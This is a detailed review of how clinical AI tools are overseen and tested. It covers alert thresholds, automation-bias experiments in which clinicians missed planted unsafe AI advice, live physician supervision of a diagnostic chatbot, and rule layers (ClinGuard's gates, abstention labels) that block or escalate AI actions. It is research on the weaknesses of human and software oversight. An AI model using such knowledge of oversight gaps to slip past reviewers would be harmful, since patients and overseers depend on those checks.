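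With only ten places, there are too many requests either way, so what counts is their average value. It is 0.70 if the tool flags 40% of people and 0.71 if it flags 30%, which gives totals of 7.0 and 7.1. The same arithmetic for other choices gives the following values, with the best in each column in bold:

| Share flagged | Requests | Value served, 40 places | Value served, 20 places | Value served, 10 places |
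|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 17.8 | **14.2** | **7.1** |
| 40% | 30 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 40 | **26.0** | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 60 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 places, flagging 60% instead of 40% increases the value served by 24%. With ten places, flagging 30% instead of 40% increases it by about 1%, which is too small a gain to justify much discussion. Extreme choices greatly reduce the value served in both cases. For example, if a manager with ten places flags nobody because ten people will come forward anyway, those ten are a random selection, and the value served is 30% lower than it could be.

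Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy is to compare the share of people the hospital would have to flag to fill its places with the share that gives the highest average value per request, then flag whichever is larger. In the example, the share with the highest average value is always about 29%, while the share needed to fill the places is 60% with 40 places and zero with ten. With more than about 24 places, the hospital should flag just enough people to fill them.

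The rule uses the average number of requests, but the actual number varies from day to day. When the tool flags 60% of people and there are 40 places, chance would leave nearly two places empty on average, so the expected value is about 25, not 26. The error shrinks as the numbers grow. The rule also matters less if staff serve people in order of their scores, because low-value requests then can't crowd out high-value ones. If staff always do this, flagging everyone can be best, at least in a model where flags take up nobody's time.

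### Sepsis checks in New York

Chan and colleagues tried the rule on records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering a risk score from Epic, a maker of electronic records, to warn of sepsis. One physician assistant monitors about 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and can check on only some of them. Each run of the simulation drew 200 patients at random and counted how many of those about to develop sepsis were checked during the shift. The researchers ran it 8,000 times and tried capacities from ten to 100 checks.

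They compared their rule with two fixed thresholds like those a hospital might choose to catch most cases without too many alerts. One flagged the top 20% of patients and caught 66% of sepsis cases. The other flagged the top 40% and caught 78%. Depending on capacity, the fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. When checks are scarce, a hospital would need about 67% more of them to make up a 40% loss.

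The physician assistant's workload explains the pattern. The simulation uses the same probabilities as the example, 0.1 and 0.6, so flagging the top 20% of 200 patients leads to about 40 requests for a check, 24 for flagged patients and 16 for the others. That suits a physician assistant who can make 40 checks. One who can make only 15 would use many of them on low-risk patients, and one who can make 100 would have 60 left over. The 40% figure is the worst result across these capacities, not an estimate of what the hospitals were losing.

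The study also compared two risk scores, each with its own best threshold. Epic's score had an AUC of 0.826, and a score the researchers trained had one of 0.806. With 10 to 30 checks available, the researchers' score found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC. With so few checks, the best thresholds flag no more than about a tenth of patients, and in this range the researchers' score was better at identifying those who would develop sepsis. The AUC also includes performance at thresholds the hospital would never use.

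Chan and colleagues propose an alternative measure, the operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds that would be best at the capacities a hospital expects to have. For capacities between 10 and 30 checks, it correctly ranked the researchers' score higher, by 0.39 to 0.34. A hospital needs more information to calculate it, including how often staff respond to flags.

The main simulation assumes that an unflagged patient who is deteriorating is no more likely to get a check than one who is recovering. This seems particularly doubtful for sepsis, because in practice a nurse is more likely to ask for help with a patient who looks ill. In a separate analysis of invented patients, the best number of people to flag was lower when those at higher risk were already more likely to come forward.

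### Three uses of simulation, and an omission

Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed studies that test CDS in a computer model of clinical care. Of the 886 studies they found that developed or evaluated CDS between 1994 and 2023, only 21 (2.4%) met their criteria for this kind of test. Most of the 21 were published in 2019 or later. They searched databases in May 2023 and excluded proprietary systems with undisclosed algorithms, so the share may be different now, especially for commercial tools.

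The 21 studies used simulation in three ways. Two only compared outcomes with and without the tool, or between versions of it. Eleven also varied their assumptions to see whether the result changed (sensitivity analysis). The remaining eight used simulation to improve the tool, for example by searching for the threshold with the lowest total cost of missed cases and false alarms.

Nineteen of the studies measured effects on patients, ten measured effects on processes such as waiting times, and six measured costs. None measured effects on clinicians, such as burnout. Only five included clinicians' behaviour or availability as inputs.

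This omission can distort the choice of threshold. If a simulation measures only the benefit to patients, extra flags appear to have no downside until clinicians run out of time. In the sepsis example, flagging the top 40% of 200 patients produces 80 flags in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. Flagging the top 8%, the share with the highest average value per request for Epic's score, produces one every half hour. Researchers could report these rates without running more simulations.

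Drafting tools also create work for clinicians, because someone has to read each draft. When Stanford assessed a tool that uses GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, Callahan and colleagues judged that they did not need to estimate its usefulness, and they examined only the ethical questions before a pilot. But a simulation could have estimated how long patients would wait for a reply on a busy day.

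### Fitting the model to one hospital

*Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (Aram, Vural and colleagues, 2026) simulates a large emergency department in the south-eastern United States. The researchers calibrated the model, meaning they adjusted its inputs to match local data, by using records of 308,196 visits to set the arrival rate, the length of each stage of care and the number of patients admitted to a ward. The average stay was 330.0 minutes in the simulation and 329.3 minutes in the real department.

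The researchers studied a decision about the whole department rather than one patient. When the waiting room becomes too crowded, the hospital can open ten beds in the hallway, bring in five temporary nurses and refuse incoming transfers. These measures take three hours to arrange. The researchers compared a reactive policy, which starts the measures when crowding reaches a threshold, with a proactive one, which uses a forecast of the waiting room six hours ahead. They ran each policy for a simulated year, ten times, at three thresholds.

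The proactive policy reduced the time spent above the threshold in every case. It also generally shortened waits and stays, but not by a statistically significant amount. The results therefore give managers more reason to adopt the policy to reduce crowding than to shorten patients' waits.

The simulation's close match on the average stay is reassuring, but it is not a strong test because the inputs came from the same hospital's records. The match also doesn't show whether ten hallway beds would help as much in reality as they do in the model. The forecasting model was trained on simulated waiting rooms, so its typical error of about 2.5 patients may be larger in a real one. A better test would be to calibrate the simulation on earlier years and check whether it predicts a later year in which the hospital changed something, such as its staffing.

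The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the forecast either. Under the proactive policy, the measures could also start if the queue had grown for four hours and more than 80% of treatment rooms were in use, a rule that requires no machine learning. Aram and colleagues could separate the forecast's effect from the rule's by running the rule alone.

### How often staff act on a flag

Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions most need checking. The Los Angeles researchers assumed that a visit from the nurse practitioner would prevent 10% of readmissions among the patients visited. When they tested lower figures, they found that using LACE or HOSPITAL to choose patients would cost more than it saved if visits prevented less than about 6–7% of readmissions. A hospital considering either score would therefore need good evidence that the visits work at least that well.

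In setting thresholds, the assumption that most needs checking is how often people act on a flag. In the example with 100 people and 40 places, suppose flagged people make a request with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. Flagging the top 60% then produces only 22 requests, and the value served falls from 26 to 13.4. Moving the threshold can't recover the loss, because the value reaches only 15 even if the tool flags everyone.

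The published estimates are weak. Chan and colleagues got the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 for the sepsis study from a clinician they worked with rather than from measurements. The APLUS tutorial starts by assuming that doctors read 80% of alerts, although it cites studies in which clinicians overrode up to 96%. Overriding an alert after reading it is different from ignoring it, but neither leads to the test the patient needs. The Stanford researchers did try rates from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

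In both models, the response rate also stays the same when the threshold changes, which alert fatigue makes unlikely. In the example, flagging 60% of people instead of 40% raised the value served from 21 to 26, assuming staff still act on 60% of flags. If the additional flags lowered that rate to 48%, the gain would disappear.

Before launch, a hospital can run the tool silently and count how often staff check on patients whom it would have flagged, which gives the rate without a flag. To learn the flag's effect, the hospital has to let clinicians use the tool, either in a simulated ward or in a small pilot. Stanford plans to follow silent running with a "loud" deployment, in which staff act on the output, and Callahan and colleagues suggest that hospitals may randomise it. If the software shows flags for a random half of the patients above the threshold, the lift, Δ, is the difference in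 how often staff check on the two halves.

The pilot should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, which took about three months in the Philadelphia trial. A hospital that planned a year's staffing from Δ measured in the first week would probably overestimate how many cases reach the reviewer.

Even an accurate response rate does not measure the quality of the review. In the Stanford simulation, the specialist always chooses the best treatment for the patients who reach her, and the New York simulation counts a sepsis case as found as soon as the physician assistant checks on the patient. If reviewers miss 20% of the wrong doses they check, a pharmacy will still let those doses through, even with enough staff to review every high dose on time.

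## Does the reviewing clinician catch errors? Experiments up to 2026

The miss rate is the share of unsafe recommendations that the reviewing clinician accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones that the clinician rejects. A hospital needs to know both, because a pharmacist who rejected every recommended dose would never miss an error but would make the dosing tool useless.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations are unsafe, so most researchers write the errors themselves and hide them among sound advice.

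### Planted errors in alerts, scans and diagnoses

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictitious patients each. Every patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system gave a correct alert about this drug. For another three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one.

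| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with none. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and the students could look up any drug in the system's built-in reference. Longer drug lists and interruptions made no significant difference.

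These results count against treating the tool and the clinician as independent safeguards. If a tool failed to warn about 10% of dangerous drugs and students still caught half of those, as they do without a tool, about 5% of dangerous drugs would get past both. At the rates in the table, students using the same tool would miss 78% of the dangerous drugs without a warning and 8% of those with one, so about 15% would get through.

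Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

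Language models write fluently, which may make their wrong answers more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

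Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three of them. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

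In a 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

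The remedy may work less well in practice. The researchers wrote the errors deliberately, and other language models can probably spot such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside it.

### The Imperial intensive care simulation

These experiments used screens and written cases. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

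Each doctor saw six patients. The doctor examined a manikin, read a paper chart and a monitor with live readings, and could question a nurse, played by a researcher who gave standard answers. The doctor then chose the two doses and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. After seeing the AI's recommendation on a screen, the doctor said how far they agreed with it, chose the doses again and could again ask for help.

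Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically. They asked this separately because a doctor can disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous.

Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The first was always safe, to establish some trust. This made 228 trials, 152 with safe advice and 76 with unsafe. One unsafe recommendation would have sharply increased noradrenaline for a patient who already had high blood pressure and an infected, leaking heart valve.

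| Doctor's response | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for senior help or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did either or both | Not reported | 92% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 21–37% for stopping safe advice, 75–91% for stopping unsafe advice, and 86–98% for either stopping unsafe advice or asking for help. Doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations, and for 8% they neither stopped the recommendation nor asked for help.

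In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare the 92% for unsafe advice with the 29% for safe advice, which makes the doctors look better at telling safe advice from unsafe than they were. The 92% includes requests for help, while the 29% includes only stops. If requests for help count as catching unsafe advice, they should also count as false alarms when the advice is safe. The false-alarm rate would then be at least 36%, the share who asked for help, and would reach 65% if no doctor both asked for help and stopped the advice.

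The 92% also depends on the senior colleague answering and recognising the danger. Festor and colleagues consider this likely, but the simulation did not include a senior colleague. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so some requests counted as catches may have had nothing to do with the AI.

Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked that colleague for help in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. (These rates average slightly less than the overall 83%, so one of the published figures is probably slightly wrong.) With requests for help included, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. If a junior doctor were covering at night and couldn't reach the senior, 79% would be the more relevant figure.

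Even a doctor who stops a dangerous dose may not be free of its influence. Doctors changed their own prescription after seeing the advice in 46% of trials. Festor and colleagues measured the effect with a standard formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

For example, a doctor who plans to give 0.10 units of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the unsafe recommendations were far from what doctors would normally give, so even a low score could mean a substantial change in dose. On average, noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which offers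 some protection.

The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors out of a correct decision. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the advice. The arguments covered the technology's benefits and limitations, and the law. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted unsafe advice that they had intended to stop. With so few doctors, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18%. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the same topics could have prevented this.

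The researchers give several reasons why their results might not carry over to a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors may have stopped them more often than they would stop subtler errors. The doctors were under no time pressure and had no other patients to attend to. The researchers invented all the advice, so its errors may not resemble those of a real system. Intensive care doctors also normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. Finally, the doctors may have been unusually wary because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, on new patients.

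The 29% is harder to interpret. The doctors' own initial doses varied widely even when they had the same information, so some probably stopped "safe" advice because they treat sepsis differently. This could become a serious problem if a tool is better than current practice. Its most valuable advice would often look strange, and a reviewer who stops whatever looks strange would remove much of the benefit along with the danger.

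### What the doctors looked at

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 38 doctors wear glasses that recorded where they were looking, although the equipment worked for only 19 of them. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on something. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they did seem to notice that something was wrong.

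The screen showed four explanations of each recommendation: how much better the AI rated it than the alternatives, its predicted effect on mortality, the patient data that had influenced it most, and three similar cases from the training data. Doctors fixated on an explanation 94 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They appear to have judged the dose mainly by comparing it with the dose they already thought was right.

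The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. They blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI screen as when looking at the patient, chart or monitor. People generally blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have studied the AI's output less closely.

Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find that doctors do look at explanations more when advice is unsafe. Doctors saw all the explanations together, so one of them might work better alone. A hospital that relies on explanations to help clinicians catch errors should plant errors and compare how often clinicians miss them with and without the explanations.

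### When unsafe advice is rare

One in three recommendations in the Imperial simulation was unsafe. No hospital would knowingly use a tool with that error rate. With a better tool, most of the recommendations the reviewer stopped would be safe, even if the reviewer's performance stayed the same.

Suppose 1% of recommendations are unsafe. Of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are unsafe, and doctors stop 83 of them. They also stop 29% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 2,871. That makes 2,954 stops, of which 97% block safe advice. In general, if p is the share of advice that is unsafe, C is the share of unsafe advice that reviewers stop, and F is the false-alarm rate, then

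share of stops that block safe advice = F × (1 − p) ÷ [F × (1 − p) + C × p]

| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe advice stopped, per 10,000 | Unsafe advice let through | Safe advice stopped | Share of stops that block safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three, as in the simulation | 2,767 | 567 | 1,933 | 41% |
| 10% | 830 | 170 | 2,610 | 76% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 2,871 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 2,897 | 99.7% |

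When 1% of recommendations are unsafe, reviewers make about 36 stops for each unsafe one they catch. If these rates held for the antibiotic dosing tool and a pharmacist needed six minutes to resolve each stop, the pharmacist would spend over three and a half hours per unsafe dose caught. That may be worthwhile if the dose could kill, but the hospital has to plan for those hours. Half of the stops would be correct only if reviewers stopped fewer than 1% of safe recommendations while still catching 83% of unsafe ones.

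The rates would probably change, however, because a doctor who had to stop 36 times to catch one real danger would learn to stop less often. This would reduce false alarms, but it would increase misses unless the doctor became better at telling safe advice from unsafe advice.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives an idea of how large this effect might be. It assumes that each recommendation seems more or less dangerous to the reviewer, who stops those that seem dangerous enough. Unsafe advice usually seems more dangerous than safe advice, but the two overlap. With the simplest version of the model, the 83% and 29% in the simulation show how well the doctors could tell the two apart. If this ability stays the same and the doctors only become more reluctant to stop advice, the model predicts the following:

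| Safe advice stopped | Unsafe advice stopped | Share of stops that block safe advice, if 1% is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (as in the simulation) | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 45% | 92% |
| 1% | 21% | 83% |

On these assumptions, doctors who stopped only 1% of safe advice would miss nearly 80% of unsafe advice, and most of the advice they did stop would be safe.

Other differences between the simulation and practice could change the rates. A long run of good advice may make reviewers less watchful. Dratsch's team encouraged this by starting with ten correct suggestions, whereas the Imperial doctors could see an unsafe recommendation after only one safe one. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are observing them. On the other hand, doctors who use a tool every day may get better at spotting its typical mistakes. A simulation with six patients can't show which of these effects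 is strongest.

A simulation with realistically rare errors would take a lot of doctors' time. To observe 76 unsafe recommendations at a rate of 1%, the researchers would have needed 7,600 trials instead of 228. At an average of 5.4 minutes per trial, that is about 684 hours instead of about 21. Simulated reviewers would reduce the time doctors spend, but somebody would first have to show that they miss the same errors as people do. A hospital could instead add a few planted errors to its reviewers' normal queue, provided the software prevented those errors from reaching patients.

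### Signing a draft

So far, the reviewer has had to accept or reject a recommendation. When the AI writes a message or a clinical note, the reviewer can also edit it before signing, but an edit does not always correct the error.

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues tested whether primary care doctors could catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Together, these figures suggest that doctors edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts but left the error in, so a hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would be misled. Most of the doctors (75%) found the drafts safe.

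Missing information is especially hard to notice. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, explains that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is on the page. Even so, the paper cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Google's g-AMIE study, described earlier, tested a whole process of this kind, from the AI's interview to the physician's signature. The AI had to avoid giving individual medical advice, which the researchers defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient.

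For comparison, Vedadi and colleagues gave the same 60 scenarios, with the same ban on giving advice, to a group of 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced doctors reviewed all the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. Another 19 doctors then judged the results.

g-AMIE kept to the bar in 90% of its conversations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the doctors. The other 10% were borderline. In one, the AI suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure. None of g-AMIE's conversations "definitely" contained individual advice, whereas 15% of the doctors' conversations did. Even so, with no definite failures in 60 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

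The result also depends on the rater, because only one person rated each conversation. When three people rated earlier AI conversations to help develop the system, they agreed about 80% of the time. A hospital that adopts the claim "the AI gives no individual advice" would therefore have to decide whether cases like the blood pressure log count as individual advice before it could test the claim.

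The comparison with doctors is not entirely fair either. Doctors usually discuss diagnoses and treatment while taking a patient's history, and the doctors in this study had not been trained to avoid doing so. The study shows that software can follow a rule against such discussion, but it is not evidence that doctors are careless.

The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages to patients, with or without edits, and asked for a follow-up consultation for the rest. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit 45% of the messages. The researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or more urgent care.

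The judges thought the reviewer's edits had improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They said the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. When a person had written the draft, edits improved the diagnosis more often, in 17–20% of cases. One reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits could improve fewer of them and worsen more.

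The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the reviewers did more harm than good. The reviewers and the judges were all experienced doctors, so the judges were not necessarily right when they disagreed with the reviewers. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different purposes in mind, since a note can serve the patient, the next doctor or the billing department. The reviewers also had no special training and could not contact the patient to check a detail.

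The study also included no planted errors, so it gives no miss rate comparable with Imperial's. And because the reviewers did not know which drafts came from the AI, the study can't show whether they would have trusted an AI draft too much.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor who can complete three consultations an hour could review about five cases. If the 6.7% of patients whose messages the reviewer did not accept also needed a full consultation, the time saved would fall to about a third. Some reviewers found the work tiring. g-AMIE's notes were longer than those written by people, and shortening them was a common edit.

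None of these figures shows whether the software would hold a message until the physician signed it, which needs a separate test.

### Watching the conversation live

A reviewer who reads a conversation afterwards can't prevent harm during it. This mattered when Google and a Boston hospital tried a related version of AMIE with real patients, because AMIE told the patients about possible diagnoses before they had seen a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) therefore had a physician watch every conversation live.

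The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Up to five days beforehand, they discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text while sharing their screen on a video call. One of seven specially trained physicians watched with their own camera and microphone off. The physician had to interrupt in any of four situations:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
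2. The AI caused the patient significant emotional distress.
3. The physician saw the potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient to correct any errors and answer questions. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to read all the transcripts and check that the supervision was working. They made no changes before continuing.

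Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's procedures, and five because the system failed. Two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Two of the 100 did not have their appointment with a doctor, so the researchers analysed 98 patients.

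The physicians did not stop any conversations under the four criteria, but they made remarks to three patients during or at the end of the conversation. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two remarks were about safety, so a hospital that counted every safety-related remark as an intervention would report two interventions instead of zero.

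Physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. That estimate applies only to similar patients, because the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with their mental health. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would send a patient who did. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging the AI with false information from the internet.

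Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. The switch left only about 50 conversations per model, and with no stops in 50 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of stops is about 6%.

The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but this is little evidence of how well they catch errors, because there may have been nothing dangerous to stop. Other physicians later rated the conversations favourably, which is some evidence that danger was rare. To measure the supervisors' miss rate, Brodeur and colleagues would have needed actors to pose as patients and describe, for example, chest pain that AMIE had been set up to dismiss.

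Live supervision also saved no clinical time, because each conversation occupied one physician from start to finish and another doctor saw the patient later. The researchers describe it as a gold standard for early studies, but it would be hard to justify for routine use unless a supervisor could watch several conversations at once. Nobody has shown that one person can do this without missing more.

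The clinic doctor who saw the patient next was supposed to receive AMIE's summary and the full transcript beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had not had a chance to read either.

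## Testing the software that withholds, escalates and authorises, 2025 to 2026

A reviewer's attention varies from case to case, which makes it slow and expensive to test. Some parts of oversight don't depend on attention. Software can withhold a dose recommendation when a blood test is missing, pass a case to a pharmacist, or hold an order until someone signs it. If developers write these rules separately from the part that gives clinical advice, testers can test the rules directly on thousands of cases without involving a clinician.

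In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) argue that ethical guidelines and later audits are not enough to keep AI systems under control. Their criteria include machine-readable policies that define what the software may do, and components that people can test independently.

The separation matters most when the advice comes from a language model. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never exceed 2,000 mg", makes an excessive dose less likely but does not rule it out. A limit in separate code applies whatever the model writes, as long as every order must pass through that code.

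### Five reasons to abstain

Gárate and colleagues designed an antibiotic adviser with two layers. Clinical rules identify antibiotic classes that might suit the patient, and governance rules determine whether the system may recommend any of them.

The system first checks that the patient's data are complete and consistent, and abstains if they are not. Otherwise, the clinical rules produce a list of candidate antibiotics. The governance rules can then veto a candidate, for example because it acts against a wider range of bacteria than the patient's infection justifies. The system never ranks its options or gives a confidence score, and it has no default recommendation.

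Every abstention carries one of five labels. The examples here apply them to the invented antibiotic dosing tool from earlier sections.

| Reason for abstaining | Example for the dosing tool |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The record contains no kidney test |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The patient takes an experimental drug that may affect the kidneys |
| Conflicting signals | One rule requires a lower dose because of poor kidney function, and another requires a higher one because of severe infection |
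| Explicit exclusion | The patient is a newborn, and the hospital has approved the tool only for adults |
| Conservative ambiguity | No rule forbids a dose, but kidney function has halved since yesterday |

The labels help testers catch a system that abstains for the wrong reason. Suppose the dosing tool can't read the date on a kidney test because the laboratory has changed its format. The tool would abstain in the 25-hour scenario, as it should, but it would also abstain for all other patients. Concordance, the main measure, compares only the decision to recommend or abstain and the class of antibiotic, so testers should also check the label. Gárate and colleagues also report how often each label occurs and how often the system makes a recommendation.

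The five categories are described as non-overlapping, but a newborn with no kidney test fits two of them, so the rules need an order of priority. "Conservative ambiguity" is also hard to test until someone defines it as a precise condition, such as a fall of 50% in a day.

Invented cases that each isolate one mechanism can't reveal faults that appear only when two things happen together. If six conditions can each take three values, there are 729 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values. A hospital could add a set like this to the single-mechanism cases with little extra work.

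Gárate and colleagues describe a methodological framework and report no findings about patient care. They used no patient data and do not claim that the adviser improves prescribing. They also do not cover how clinicians would use it.

### ClinGuard's gates and verdicts

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to software that carries out tasks. A language model proposes an action, and independent code decides whether it may go ahead. The main example is transferring a hospital patient to a skilled nursing facility, for which staff must assemble documents, check insurance rules and wait for replies.

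The code puts each proposal through five gates and stops at the first one it fails:

1. **Scope and privacy.** The software has permission to take this action and use these data.
2. **Evidence.** Every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. **Policy.** The patient meets the prerequisites, and no rule prohibits the action.
4. **Completeness.** The proposal is complete and does not contradict itself.
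5. **Accountability.** The action has a risk level, a responsible person and any signatures it needs.

The four possible verdicts are "approve", which lets the action proceed; "revise", which returns the proposal with instructions for correcting it; "veto", which blocks it; and "escalate", which sends it to a person. In one worked example, the model proposes sending a patient's documents without a screening form that some patients need before they enter a nursing facility. The verdict is "revise", with an instruction to attach the form and try again.

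A test of the signature gate has to start with a proposal that passes the other four gates, because the code stops at the first failure and would otherwise never check the signature.

The thresholds are part of the rules, and each has a version number, so if an action harms a patient, investigators can see which threshold applied at the time. By default, the rules treat information that software extracts from free text as unknown if confidence is below 90%. Wu and colleagues expect hospitals to require at least 95% for irreversible actions and less for routine paperwork. A hospital may adjust a threshold only within a range set in advance, and it can't switch off certain rules, such as the one that prevents approval while uncertainty is unresolved.

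To set a threshold, the hospital runs the system silently and collects at least a few hundred proposals for each type of task and hospital unit. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample, including many cases close to the threshold. Wu and colleagues treat disagreement among these clinicians as a sign that the rule is too vague.

A rule can't block anything until it has passed three sets of test cases: proposals it must catch, legitimate proposals it must let through, and proposals it must mark as undetermined. Whenever someone changes a rule, the hospital repeats these tests and runs the new version on past proposals. Staff review any proposal that the new version blocks but the old one allowed. If the new version allows something that the old one blocked, a named person must approve the change.

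### What ClinGuard has demonstrated

Much of the design is still a proposal:

| Part of ClinGuard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gates, verdicts and decision log | Built and run on past patient records |
| Rules for a type of task | Built only for transfers to nursing facilities |
| Confidence thresholds | Built with default values, but not adjusted to any hospital's data |
| Automatic reduction of the software's freedom to act | Built, but never triggered in live use |
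| Sending actions to a commercial record system | Specified but not built |
| Effects on patients and staff | Not evaluated; Duke University plans a trial |

Wu and colleagues tested the gates by planting faults in copies of 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. They made five copies of each proposal, each with a single fault. They counted a fault as intercepted if the relevant check reacted to the faulty copy but not to the original.

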